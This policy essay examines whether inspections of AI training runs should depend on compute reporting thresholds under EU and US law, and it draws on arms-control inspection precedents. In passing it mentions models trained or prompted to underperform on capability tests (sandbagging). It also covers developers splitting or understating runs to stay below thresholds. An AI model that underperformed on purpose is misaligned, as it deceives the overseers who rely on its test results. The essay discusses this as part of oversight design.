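# Inspecting AI training runs without relying on compute reporting thresholds

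## What reporting thresholds and inspection rights are

Companies make advanced AI models by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Several governments now require developers to give the authorities some information once the amount of calculation behind a model passes a set level, called a reporting threshold. Inspection rights allow an outsider to examine the work by visiting the data centre, reading its logs or testing the model. A law can grant these rights above the threshold, below it, or regardless of it. People easily confuse reporting thresholds with inspection rights because the two tend to appear in the same statute and sometimes use the same number.

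### Training runs and their compute

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, hundreds of billions of them in larger models, which together determine the output for a given input. A training run is the computing process that sets or changes those numbers. Most of that computing is usually pre-training. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe pre-training as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities and treat its start as the start of the model's life cycle, though smaller experimental runs may come first.

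Post-training is the training that follows pre-training. It can include fine-tuning, in which the developer repeats much the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. It can also include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every attempt uses compute, so this stage can require a lot of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and treats the figure as a possible sign that the balance was shifting towards post-training.

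Compute here means the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Regulators look at the total for the whole training run, not FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Developers estimate the total from the size of the model or from the hardware.

The estimate from size rests on a rule of thumb that Erben and colleagues derive as follows. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations for each parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or four operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

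6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate needs no knowledge of the model at all. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for this work, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, and training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose 20,000 such chips run at 40% for 9 million seconds, which is about 104 days:

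20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (9 × 10^6) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two answers agree because the example's numbers were chosen to make them agree. Across 23 real models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The size formula alone is fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula should count only the active parameters.

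The invented run's 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP is about seven times a threshold of 10^25 and 72% of a threshold of 10^26. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and adding 30% brings the total to about 9.4 × 10^25, still below the higher threshold. If 7.2 × 10^25 covered only pre-training, and post-training took a fifth of the whole budget as in DeepSeek's case, the total would be 9 × 10^25, which is also below it. But a hardware count that came out 1.4 times higher than the size formula would give 1.01 × 10^26, so the choice of method can decide whether a run near a threshold exceeds it.

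The choice of what to count can also affect whether a training run crosses a threshold. European law uses cumulative compute, which the European Commission generally reads to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Erben and colleagues would also have excluded the compute used to generate training text that a developer could reuse elsewhere, though they concede that a recital of the AI Act lists it among the things to count.

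### The thresholds on the books

At the end of 2026, the compute thresholds that matter are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives that law's revenue figure.

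| Line | Where | Main duties for the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | EU (indicative) | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | European Commission |
| Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | EU | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft | European Commission |
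| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new model; report critical safety incidents | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 10^26 FLOP and high revenue (over $500 million a year in California) | The same states | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk; in Illinois, undergo outside audits; in New York and Illinois, keep ownership details on file with the state | Future of Privacy Forum, California State Assembly |

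The 10^23 FLOP line is only a guide to whether something is a "general-purpose AI model", the AI Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which falls outside the category. An unusually versatile model qualifies even if it is below the line. A developer whose model crosses this line does not have to notify anyone, but must have the paperwork ready in case the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, asks for it.

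A developer must notify the European Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins, so the notice may arrive before the model is fully trained or even exists. The notice states the compute to two significant figures and explains the method, so the invented run above would be listed as 7.2 × 10^25. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than this figure suggests, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

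The EU's legal test for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. The European Commission says the standard is not fixed and will rise as the best models improve. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only compute triggers the duty to notify, whether for a new model or a large enough modification of an existing one. A developer that reached the frontier with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model some other way.

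The EU's threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The summer's amendments to the Act left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, which would match the American thresholds.

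By contrast, none of the state duties in the Future of Privacy Forum's June 2026 comparison of California, New York and Illinois requires a developer to announce a training run. Illinois' bill was still awaiting signature at the time, but by September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws. Developers must report accidents and near-accidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and must publish the required information about a model when they release it. A state could therefore learn of a run of 10^26 FLOP only after the run had finished.

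Congress has passed nothing comparable. A draft that two House members released in June used the same 10^26 threshold but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act of July, dropped the exemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the basic duties would begin the day a developer trains past the compute threshold. The bill's heavier duties depend on a company's size and spending, which lawyers call an entity-based rule. Independent verification, for example, is reserved for "very large" developers, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). By early December, a revised FRONTIER Act had two stricter rivals, one of which would require government approval before an advanced model's release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

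### When a party must report, and when an outsider may look

In the strict sense, a reporting threshold is the level of compute or capability at which a developer or a state must notify an authority. An inspection right is an outside party's legal power to examine a site, its records, its chips, a model or a training run. Such a right needs an access trigger, the fact or event that entitles inspectors to enter or to demand information. The trigger may be a notification, the existence of a large data centre, a company's size, a serious incident, a tip from an employee or a scheduled date.

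The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and states that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. Erben and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks. The first is to establish that a declared figure is true, for instance by asking for both the size estimate and the hardware estimate and comparing them. The second is to find runs that nobody declared. A right of access that begins with a notification helps with the first task but hardly at all with the second, because inspectors receive no notification of an undeclared run.

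A bill before Congress in October 2025 used a single compute threshold for both reporting and inspection. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the developer of any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train would have to join a federal programme and hand over code, training data and the model's parameters on request. A single threshold is simple, but it would exclude the invented run at 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would not have to take part, so officials could not use the programme to check whether that figure was accurate or had been understated to fall below the threshold.

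European law separates the duty to notify, which starts at 10^25, from the power to demand information, which covers providers of general-purpose models above and below that threshold. The Commission has held its enforcement powers, which include access to models for evaluation, since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It first used them formally on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance. No notification of a large run triggered these requests. It is an inference from how the provisions fit together that access does not depend on notification. Access does require the company to be the provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market.

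The party that reports can be different from the party whose premises or records are inspected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would verify the notice before switching them on. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's defunct SB 1047 placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as on developers.

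A rule could go further and base inspection rights on the number of chips at a site. For example, it could require notice above 10^26 FLOP but let inspectors enter any site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the performance of the site's mix of AI chips). The example run, on its 20,000 chips, would require no notice, but inspectors could enter on the first day. If the same run used 8,000 chips for 260 days, the total would still be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but inspectors would lose their right to enter. A drafter who separates access from the reporting threshold must still choose another condition for access, and developers will find ways to avoid meeting that one too.

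## The case for and against tying inspections to the reporting threshold

Suppose a law lets inspectors examine any training run that its developer has reported as exceeding 10^26 FLOP. One developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, reports it and is inspected. A second uses the same amount but doesn't report it. A third uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP and has nothing to report. Inspectors can't distinguish the second developer from the third from outside, and the law doesn't let them inspect either one to find out.

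This circularity is the simplest argument for basing inspections on something other than the reporting threshold. Other arguments concern what a threshold measures. The counterarguments are mostly practical, and some are good.

### Checking a claim to be below the threshold

A drafter could try to avoid this circularity by tying the right to inspect to a run's actual size instead of its reported size. Inspectors would then be entitled to examine a large run even if its developer had not reported it. But they would have to show how large the run was before anyone had to let them in, and they would need an inspection to get the best evidence of its size.

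Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a compute estimate based on model size and training tokens with one based on hardware use cannot expose fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. A developer that ran 20,000 H100s for 250 days at 40% of peak speed would use about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If it reported only half the days and half the training tokens, both estimates would come to about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch as implausible only at around a factor of ten. They write that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

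Ruling out undeclared runs is harder, since inspectors have to prove a negative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check that the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

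By a rough calculation, inspectors would have to account for most of the computing at a site with 20,000 H100s to rule out a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take roughly 69 million chip-hours. The site has 175 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 106 million of them, or 60%. If the hidden run reached 60% of peak speed, it would take only 46 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for 74% of the year's total. The operator would have declared all the work they were checking to be below the threshold, so a right of access that begins above the threshold would not cover any of it.

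*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with some of the strictest compute thresholds, but its inspections do not depend on them. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so larger groups of chips would be monitored whatever their owner says about the size of a run. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

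A defender of the link can correctly answer that evidence also comes from sources other than the developer's report. An employee may talk, or a supposedly small model may perform suspiciously well. But an authority that acts on such evidence is acting on suspicion, which is a different trigger for access. The circularity argument therefore defeats a rule that allows inspections only on the basis of the developer's report, but it does not settle how broad any other grounds for inspection should be.

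### Capabilities that nobody has tested

Some rules and proposals set the threshold at a capability instead of an amount of compute. Tying inspections to this kind of threshold is more circular, because a developer can calculate a run's compute from its plans before it starts, but can measure a capability only once there is a model to test. If inspectors may test a model only after it has crossed the threshold, someone else, normally the developer, must test it first.

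Tests can also miss capabilities they are meant to detect. Erben and colleagues point out that a model may fail a task because the testers prompted it badly, that developers can train or prompt a model to underperform on benchmarks (known as sandbagging), and that testers may evaluate a different version from the one in use. Measuring capabilities seems to be getting harder. The November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, assesses how far public models can speed up AI research and is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

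Judging whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold can require extensive access to the company. METR staff recently spent months, with deep access to Anthropic, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays their estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The faster trend became clear only when the company's unreleased models were included. Inspectors who needed proof that the company had crossed the threshold before they could get access could not have done this investigation.

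Developers have recently proposed pretraining loss as an intermediate measure. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and says that a later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says that nobody may be testing for them today. Regulators cannot write a capability threshold for something nobody has thought of. A loss threshold avoids that problem, but someone still has to run the model on an agreed set of text, and companies currently use different ones.

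### How thresholds drift

Training compute is easy to calculate, but the level of capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to changes over time. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the current rate for the largest models well. One recent figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers complete the same language-model training task as fast as they can on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain over 82 recorded improvements. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 5.7-fold a year. The figure probably overstates the fall in FLOP, because some improvements use the chips more efficiently without reducing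 the number of operations. The contest model is also small, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A single yearly rate is therefore a simplification, and the rate near 10^26 FLOP could be higher or lower than the contest suggests.

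Take a more cautious threefold fall each year. If a capability takes C FLOP today, it takes C / 3^t after t years. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP now would then need

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

two years later. That is far below the American thresholds and barely above the European one. About a month later it falls below the European one too. The invented run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would shrink to 8 × 10^24 over the same two years, so its developer would not have to notify anyone, in Brussels or Sacramento, of a model just as capable as today's. At the speedrun's rate, a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today would cost about 3 × 10^24.

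The decline may not be smooth. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A compute threshold works as intended if OpenAI sped up by using much more compute, because bigger runs lead to more reports, but it misses the change if OpenAI learned to get more from each operation.

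The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI attributes the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says that gains in compute efficiency, as opposed to more compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The sevenfold change is therefore not a new drift rate and does not justify dividing the 10^26 threshold by seven. But even on gw's account, part of the gain came from two years of research taking effect within months, which is faster than most legislatures amend a threshold.

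Legislators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but there are also reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, regardless of their capabilities. Drift matters less on that view, since the leading companies have tended to use their efficiency gains for even larger runs. They suggest, as one option, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This is sensible for routine reporting, but it is awkward as the boundary of an inspection right because which runs are "known" depends heavily in practice on what developers declare, and an undeclared run would not move the threshold.

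### What the total leaves out

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which compute to count toward a threshold. Post-training has changed the most. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model or similar system, so leaving it out made little difference. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded both figures a year later. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pre-training in xAI's Grok 4. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, counting only pre-training gives a total below the American threshold,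 while counting both gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

Those extra operations affect what the model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss misses that gain, as does a count of pre-training compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. A limit on pre-training would give companies a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

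Counting all the compute is difficult in practice, as AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go, shows. Erben and colleagues calculate that it spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching for each good move and only about 10^11 learning from it. A count limited to the learning step would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. They would include the search, because the practice games depended on the state of the model at the time and would have been of little use for training another one.

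The compute behind modern practice data is harder to estimate. Developers differ in how many generated answers they discard, so the same training example can take very different amounts of compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed how much compute they used for training.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger parent, raises a similar problem because the European total leaves out the parent's training. Suppose the parent took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the child 2 × 10^25. The child may have much of the parent's ability at a small fraction of the compute. A regulator can at least start with the parent's report if its developer filed one, but otherwise can't learn anything about the parent from the child's total.

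The training total does not include compute spent after training. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by working through more steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three measures of capability began to rise faster at about the time companies increased both reinforcement learning and the compute used in answering. A fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used in answering from a developer's training total because customers also decide how much of it to use. That is reasonable for a rule about developers, but it means that two models with the same total may differ greatly in what they can do.

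Developers can also split a run across several data centres. If four data centres with 5,000 chips each jointly perform a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, each performs only 3 × 10^25. The developer knows the total, but a cloud company that rents out one of the four sites does not, and an inspector with access only to that site would find nothing above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that wanted to break an agreement to train in this way, so they think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres. Continuous training makes the threshold hard to apply even when no one intends to deceive. If a company updates a model every week for years, it is not obvious when one run ends and the next begins.

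Better definitions would close some of these gaps. Erben and colleagues propose that developers count by default all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, report both estimates, and use their geometric mean. The invented run's estimates of 7.2 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 would give 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. But the proposal would also excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these made up less than 20% of the total, so a run reported at 9 × 10^25 could have used slightly more than 1.1 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues also warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods that stay within its wording. If inspectors could enter a site because of the chips in it, they would not need to establish the run's total first.

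### Why many would keep the link

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in 2024, when a now-revoked American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. They presented training compute as an "initial filter". It correlates with capability, a developer can easily calculate it before the run begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Using less compute to avoid the rules is also partly self-defeating because, other things being equal, it produces a weaker model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposed using compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, and more precise measures of capability and risk to decide on safeguards.

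Much of this argument still holds. Compute is still the only measure that a developer knows before the model exists. But a year later Heim himself, writing with Erben and others, said that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. The point about evasion holds up least well now, because a developer can stay below a pre-training threshold and recover much of the lost capability through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

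Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a filter for deciding who gets attention first, and did not argue that an authority should have no power to inspect anyone else. Inspectors who see only the runs the filter catches can discover that some of them are harmless, but they will never learn which dangerous runs it missed. Inspecting a small random sample of the other runs would help. Suppose an authority has a register of several hundred runs declared to be below the threshold, and 5% of the declarations are false. If a thorough inspection always reveals the truth, 30 random inspections have about a 79% chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.95^30), and 59 have about a 95% chance. Sampling works only for runs on the register.

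The better reasons for keeping the link are predictability and the protection of small developers, which have little to do with measurement. A company planning a data centre years ahead wants to know whether inspectors will come, and it can work that out from a compute threshold. Larger training runs also require more money. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a threshold at that level spares most university groups and start-ups. For a ten-person company below it, the legal fees and lost time from an inspection could be greater than the risk justifies. This protection is weakening because a fixed threshold catches smaller developers as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Still, a right to inspect anybody at any time seems hard to justify as proportionate.

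A numerical threshold also limits what inspectors can demand. A government that can demand entry whenever it claims to be worried has a pretext for espionage, and Scher and colleagues list the leakage of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty. A host has firmer grounds for refusing if it can point to a number. Few people can do inspections, too. Erben and colleagues wanted to raise the European threshold partly because the present one would cover more models than the authority could evaluate properly. A rule covering every owner of more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would add to the workload.

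These are serious objections to unlimited access, but they are weaker against separating inspections from the reporting threshold, because a rule based on the number of chips at a site can be just as predictable and can spare small developers just as well. Tying inspections to the reporting threshold does save work, since the developer does the calculation once and the authority uses it for everything.

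### A separate right for doubtful cases

The middle position keeps the threshold for routine reporting and adds a right to examine doubtful cases of any size, so the great majority of small developers would never be inspected. Several suggestions by Erben and colleagues point towards such a right, though they do not propose it by name. More compute usually produces better scores, so they suggest that regulators use scaling laws to estimate from a model's scores how much compute it probably needed. Regulators could use these estimates to spot-check models declared well below the threshold and investigate any that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Protected channels for whistleblowers would supply other leads.

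I think this is the most defensible arrangement, but it is not cheap.

The test for doubtful cases will flag honest developers that train efficiently. Suppose a company reports using 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that performs like last year's models trained with 10^26. If training efficiency triples each year, an honest company should achieve exactly this, but a regulator relying on last year's curve would see a threefold understatement. Even on an up-to-date curve, a company well ahead of its rivals would appear to be underreporting, and to clear it, inspectors would have to examine closely the technique that put it ahead.

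The test will also miss some of the most important cases. A regulator cannot compare scores for an unreleased model, and a developer who expects the comparison can make a released model underperform. In those cases, the regulator depends on insiders or on some knowledge of who owns the chips.

Small companies below the threshold would have to keep records of runs they never have to report, even if no inspector ever visited, because an inspector who arrives six months after a run needs logs. The authority would also need inspectors in reserve for cases it cannot schedule.

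The hardest choice is how much suspicion should justify an inspection. If inspectors need near-proof that a run exceeded the threshold, a developer that doesn't report its run is as safe from inspection as before. But accepting allegations without evidence would let a competitor or a hostile government trigger an inspection whenever it wants to see inside a developer's operations.

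## How arms control treaties separate notification from inspection

In 1986 European governments agreed on how much suspicion should justify an inspection of military exercises. A state had to give a reason for an inspection, but the host could not delay the visit by disputing that reason. No host had to accept more than three inspections a year. A separate rule set the size of exercise that a state had to announce in advance.

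Later treaties on tanks, chemical weapons and nuclear material separate notification from inspection in other ways, so governments clearly can write an inspection right that does not depend on a reporting threshold. Such rights have mostly failed in use, when a host refused entry or no government was willing to make the accusation needed to start an inspection.

### The Stockholm and Vienna rules

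A large military exercise near a border looks much like preparation for an invasion. To reduce the fear this causes, the 35 states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which came from both Cold War blocs and the neutral countries, agreed to notify one another of large exercises. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) contains the original rules. The CSCE later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members have revised the rules several times. The current edition is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

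The 1986 thresholds below come from the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, and the 2011 thresholds from the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

| Duty of the host state | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Announce an exercise 42 days ahead | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
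| Invite observers from all the other states | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Accept inspections | Up to three a year, with no minimum number of troops | Up to three a year, with no minimum number of troops |

Observers are guests at a military exercise that the host has announced. They follow the host's programme and guides, and the host may examine their binoculars before approving their use. Inspectors choose which area to inspect, bring their own maps and cameras, and may survey the area from the ground, from the air or both.

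Under the Stockholm rules, the inspecting state sends a request giving its reasons and the area's coordinates. The host must reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. The team has at most four members, who may split into two groups, and it must finish within 48 hours of reaching the area. The inspecting state then sends its report to every participating state. The host pays for most of the visit.

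The host must accept a request for an inspection unless it has already received three inspections that year, or one from the requesting state. It may keep inspectors out of defence installations, ships, vehicles, aircraft and other sensitive points, but these exclusions must be as few and as small as possible. It may not declare a whole training ground off limits to prevent an inspection.

The inspection right still depends partly on the reporting threshold. A state may inspect an area only if an exercise large enough to require notification is under way there, or if the state believes that one is. Under paragraph 72, a dispute about the state's reasons may not prevent or delay the visit. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove the size of an exercise before they can inspect it, which removes the circularity that a threshold creates.

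The 1986 text also allowed inspections only when the host's compliance was "in doubt". Negotiators dropped that phrase in 1994 (Lachowski 2004, *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*). By then inspections had become routine, and states used them to learn about one another's forces as well as to check compliance.

The separate inspection right may have made the threshold easier to negotiate. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Western negotiators accepted a higher notification level than they thought best because they did not want to lose the agreement over a couple of thousand men. They would have given up more by doing so if inspectors could visit only announced exercises.

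Two more rights work without a troop threshold. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) lets a state ask for an explanation of any unusual and militarily significant activity away from a force's normal bases. The other state has 48 hours to answer and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, another 48 hours to attend a meeting. States may also make evaluation visits to check the lists of units and equipment that governments exchange every year. A country receives one visit for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 a year.

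### An exercise too small to announce

Suppose a country assembles 8,000 troops and 200 tanks for an exercise. Both figures are below the 2011 thresholds, so it announces nothing. A neighbour sees tanks arriving by rail and suspects the force is larger.

The neighbour sends its request at 9 a.m. on Monday. The host must answer by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the inspection team can cross the border by 9 p.m. that day. If the team reaches the training area at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, it can stay until 6 a.m. on Friday. The host cannot keep the team out on the grounds that the exercise is too small to announce, even if that is true.

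The inspectors enter before anyone has established how many troops there are. If they conclude that there are about 8,000, the host has broken no rule. The neighbour has used its only inspection of that country for the year, and the host has to accept two more from other states. If they find 9,500, the host should have given notice six weeks earlier.

Four inspectors cannot count 8,000 soldiers in two days, so they estimate the number by identifying units, looking at vehicles and, if the host allows it, talking to commanders. The inspection area can also be very large, because the Stockholm text limits it only to what an army-level exercise would need. Lachowski reports that Russia tried and failed to cap it at 18,000 square kilometres, more than half the size of Belgium. Inspectors can distinguish 8,000 troops from 30,000 with such an estimate, but it would be much less reliable for distinguishing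 8,000 from 9,500.

"Snap" exercises, which commanders order without warning their troops, create another gap. The host has to announce them only when they start, not 42 days ahead, and need not invite observers unless they last more than 72 hours. A state that requested an inspection the moment a snap exercise began might wait 36 hours to enter the country. With that delay, it would miss a 30-hour exercise and see at most the last day of a 60-hour one. The exemption exists because armies need to test their readiness, but it can cover very large movements. In February 2014, Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea.

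States can also plan exercises to stay below the notification threshold. Czechoslovak critics complained that the number of notifiable NATO exercises fell from 30 in 1986 to 17 planned for 1987, partly because West Germany was holding divisional exercises of 10,000 to 12,000 troops, just under the threshold at the time. After the Cold War, notifiable exercises became rarer without any intent to evade, because forces were smaller and more effective. Lachowski counts seven in the whole region in 2000, one in 2001, three in 2002 and one in 2003.

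By then governments were learning very little from the notification rule, and diplomats proposed lowering the thresholds or requiring each country to announce its largest exercise whatever its size. They agreed on neither, but a 2012 decision encouraged states to voluntarily announce their most significant exercises below the thresholds. Inspections continued throughout, and because only one exercise required notification in 2001, most of that year's inspections must have been of areas where nobody had announced anything.

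### Three inspections or seven

A yearly limit protects the host from harassment, but it also creates a way to avoid inspection. Three friendly governments could each inspect an ally in January and leave it free of inspections for the rest of the year. The Stockholm negotiators saw this, and a chairman's statement annexed to the text commits states not to use their alliances to get around the system. Members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, also declared that they would not inspect one another. Even without collusion, states tended to use up one another's quotas in the first months of the year, which Lachowski describes as a persistent problem.

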